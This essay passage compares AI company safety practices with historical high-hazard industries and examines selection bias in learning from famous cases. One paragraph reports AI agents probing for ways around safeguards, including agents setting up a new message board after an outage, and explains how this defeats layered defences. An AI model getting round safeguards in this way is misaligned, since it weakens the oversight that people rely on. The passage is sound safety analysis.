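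Their best idea is a test for telling learning from drift. A company that is learning should change its rules when it gets new safety information, while one that is drifting should loosen them when competition increases. The public record so far contains both patterns. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals in 2025, and Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule and stricter reviews. Loosening in response to competition and tightening after an accident is roughly what one would expect of a company that drifts until something goes wrong. But these are only a few revisions at two companies, and Anthropic had a serious argument for its change.

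### Which differences matter most

The most familiar difficulty is that the developers have nearly all the expertise. The Los Alamos physicists, the AEC and the molecular biologists all faced this problem, and the Drell panel's answer was to have rival laboratories review each other. Barkett and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse in AI with every year of progress, because people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them. Borrowing staff from the developers, or hiring their former employees after a cooling-off period, could narrow the gap in expertise.

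Commercial rivalry does more damage because it weakens both peer evaluation and conditional promises. But law can change that rivalry. A treaty did so for CFCs, and shared liability gave competing reactor owners a common interest.

The hazard from AI changes with each model, so law cannot define it permanently. This change also limits how well panels, numerical targets and graded containment can work, because all three worked best when last year's evidence still applied. It also makes the speed of a safety structure more important. INPO's two-year cycle suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may replace its best model several times in two years.

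AI systems also act, which nothing in the older cases did. Unlike the hot gas that got past the O-rings, they can look for a way around a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had a new message board within four days of an outage. This ability to get around safeguards undermines the calculation behind layered defences. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If an agent able to defeat the first can defeat the second half the time, both fail once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Common causes of failure had already made such estimates unreliable for reactors, but with AI the common cause may be the system's own ability.

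AI agents misbehave in small ways often enough for companies to study these near misses. The physicists and biologists lacked such incidents; there was, for example, no smaller version of a collider destroying the Earth for physicists to study. In having near misses to learn from, AI companies resemble the air traffic controllers and aircraft-carrier crews of high-reliability theory. Companies benefit only if staff report the incidents and managers act on them. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation.

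### What well-known cases leave out

People tend to learn from famous cases, but the reasons cases become famous distort the lesson. Disasters, for example, attract investigators. Suppose that 1,000 organisations do dangerous work and that 900 of them overrule a safety objection in a given year. Nine of those 900 have a disaster, as does one of the other 100. An investigator who studied only the ten disasters would find an overruled objection in nine of them, and might well conclude that overruling objections helped cause them. Yet the disaster rate was 1 per cent in both groups. Barkett and colleagues studied only disasters, so they could have made this mistake.

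Successes distort in the other direction. Tooze (2026) observes in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to pick stories with reassuring endings, often without stating the ending. The story of the nuclear arms race is comforting partly because everyone knows there was no nuclear war. None of the seven cases here ended in the worst outcome people feared. For the atmosphere and the colliders, observer selection guarantees this, because the worst outcome would have left no one to study it.

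The seven cases also leave out products such as asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades after the first warnings. Including them would make voluntary restraint look rarer and DuPont's delay more ordinary. Six of the seven cases are mainly American, and all seven left public records. An organisation that successfully hid its dangers, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did for years, is much less likely to appear in such a list.

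Comparisons that hold something constant are less vulnerable to this bias. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had the same faulty type of valve and misleading instruments, but only the Davis-Besse operators recovered. INPO and Responsible Care both asked competitors to improve together, but only INPO was backed by insurers and a regulator. Many of the same oil companies drilled in American and European waters, but workers died at very different rates. Each pair still differs in several ways. Davis-Besse, for example, was running at low power. But these comparisons give better grounds for advice than a single famous story. AI companies could make more of them possible by publishing comparable records of their incidents and of alarms that no incident followed.
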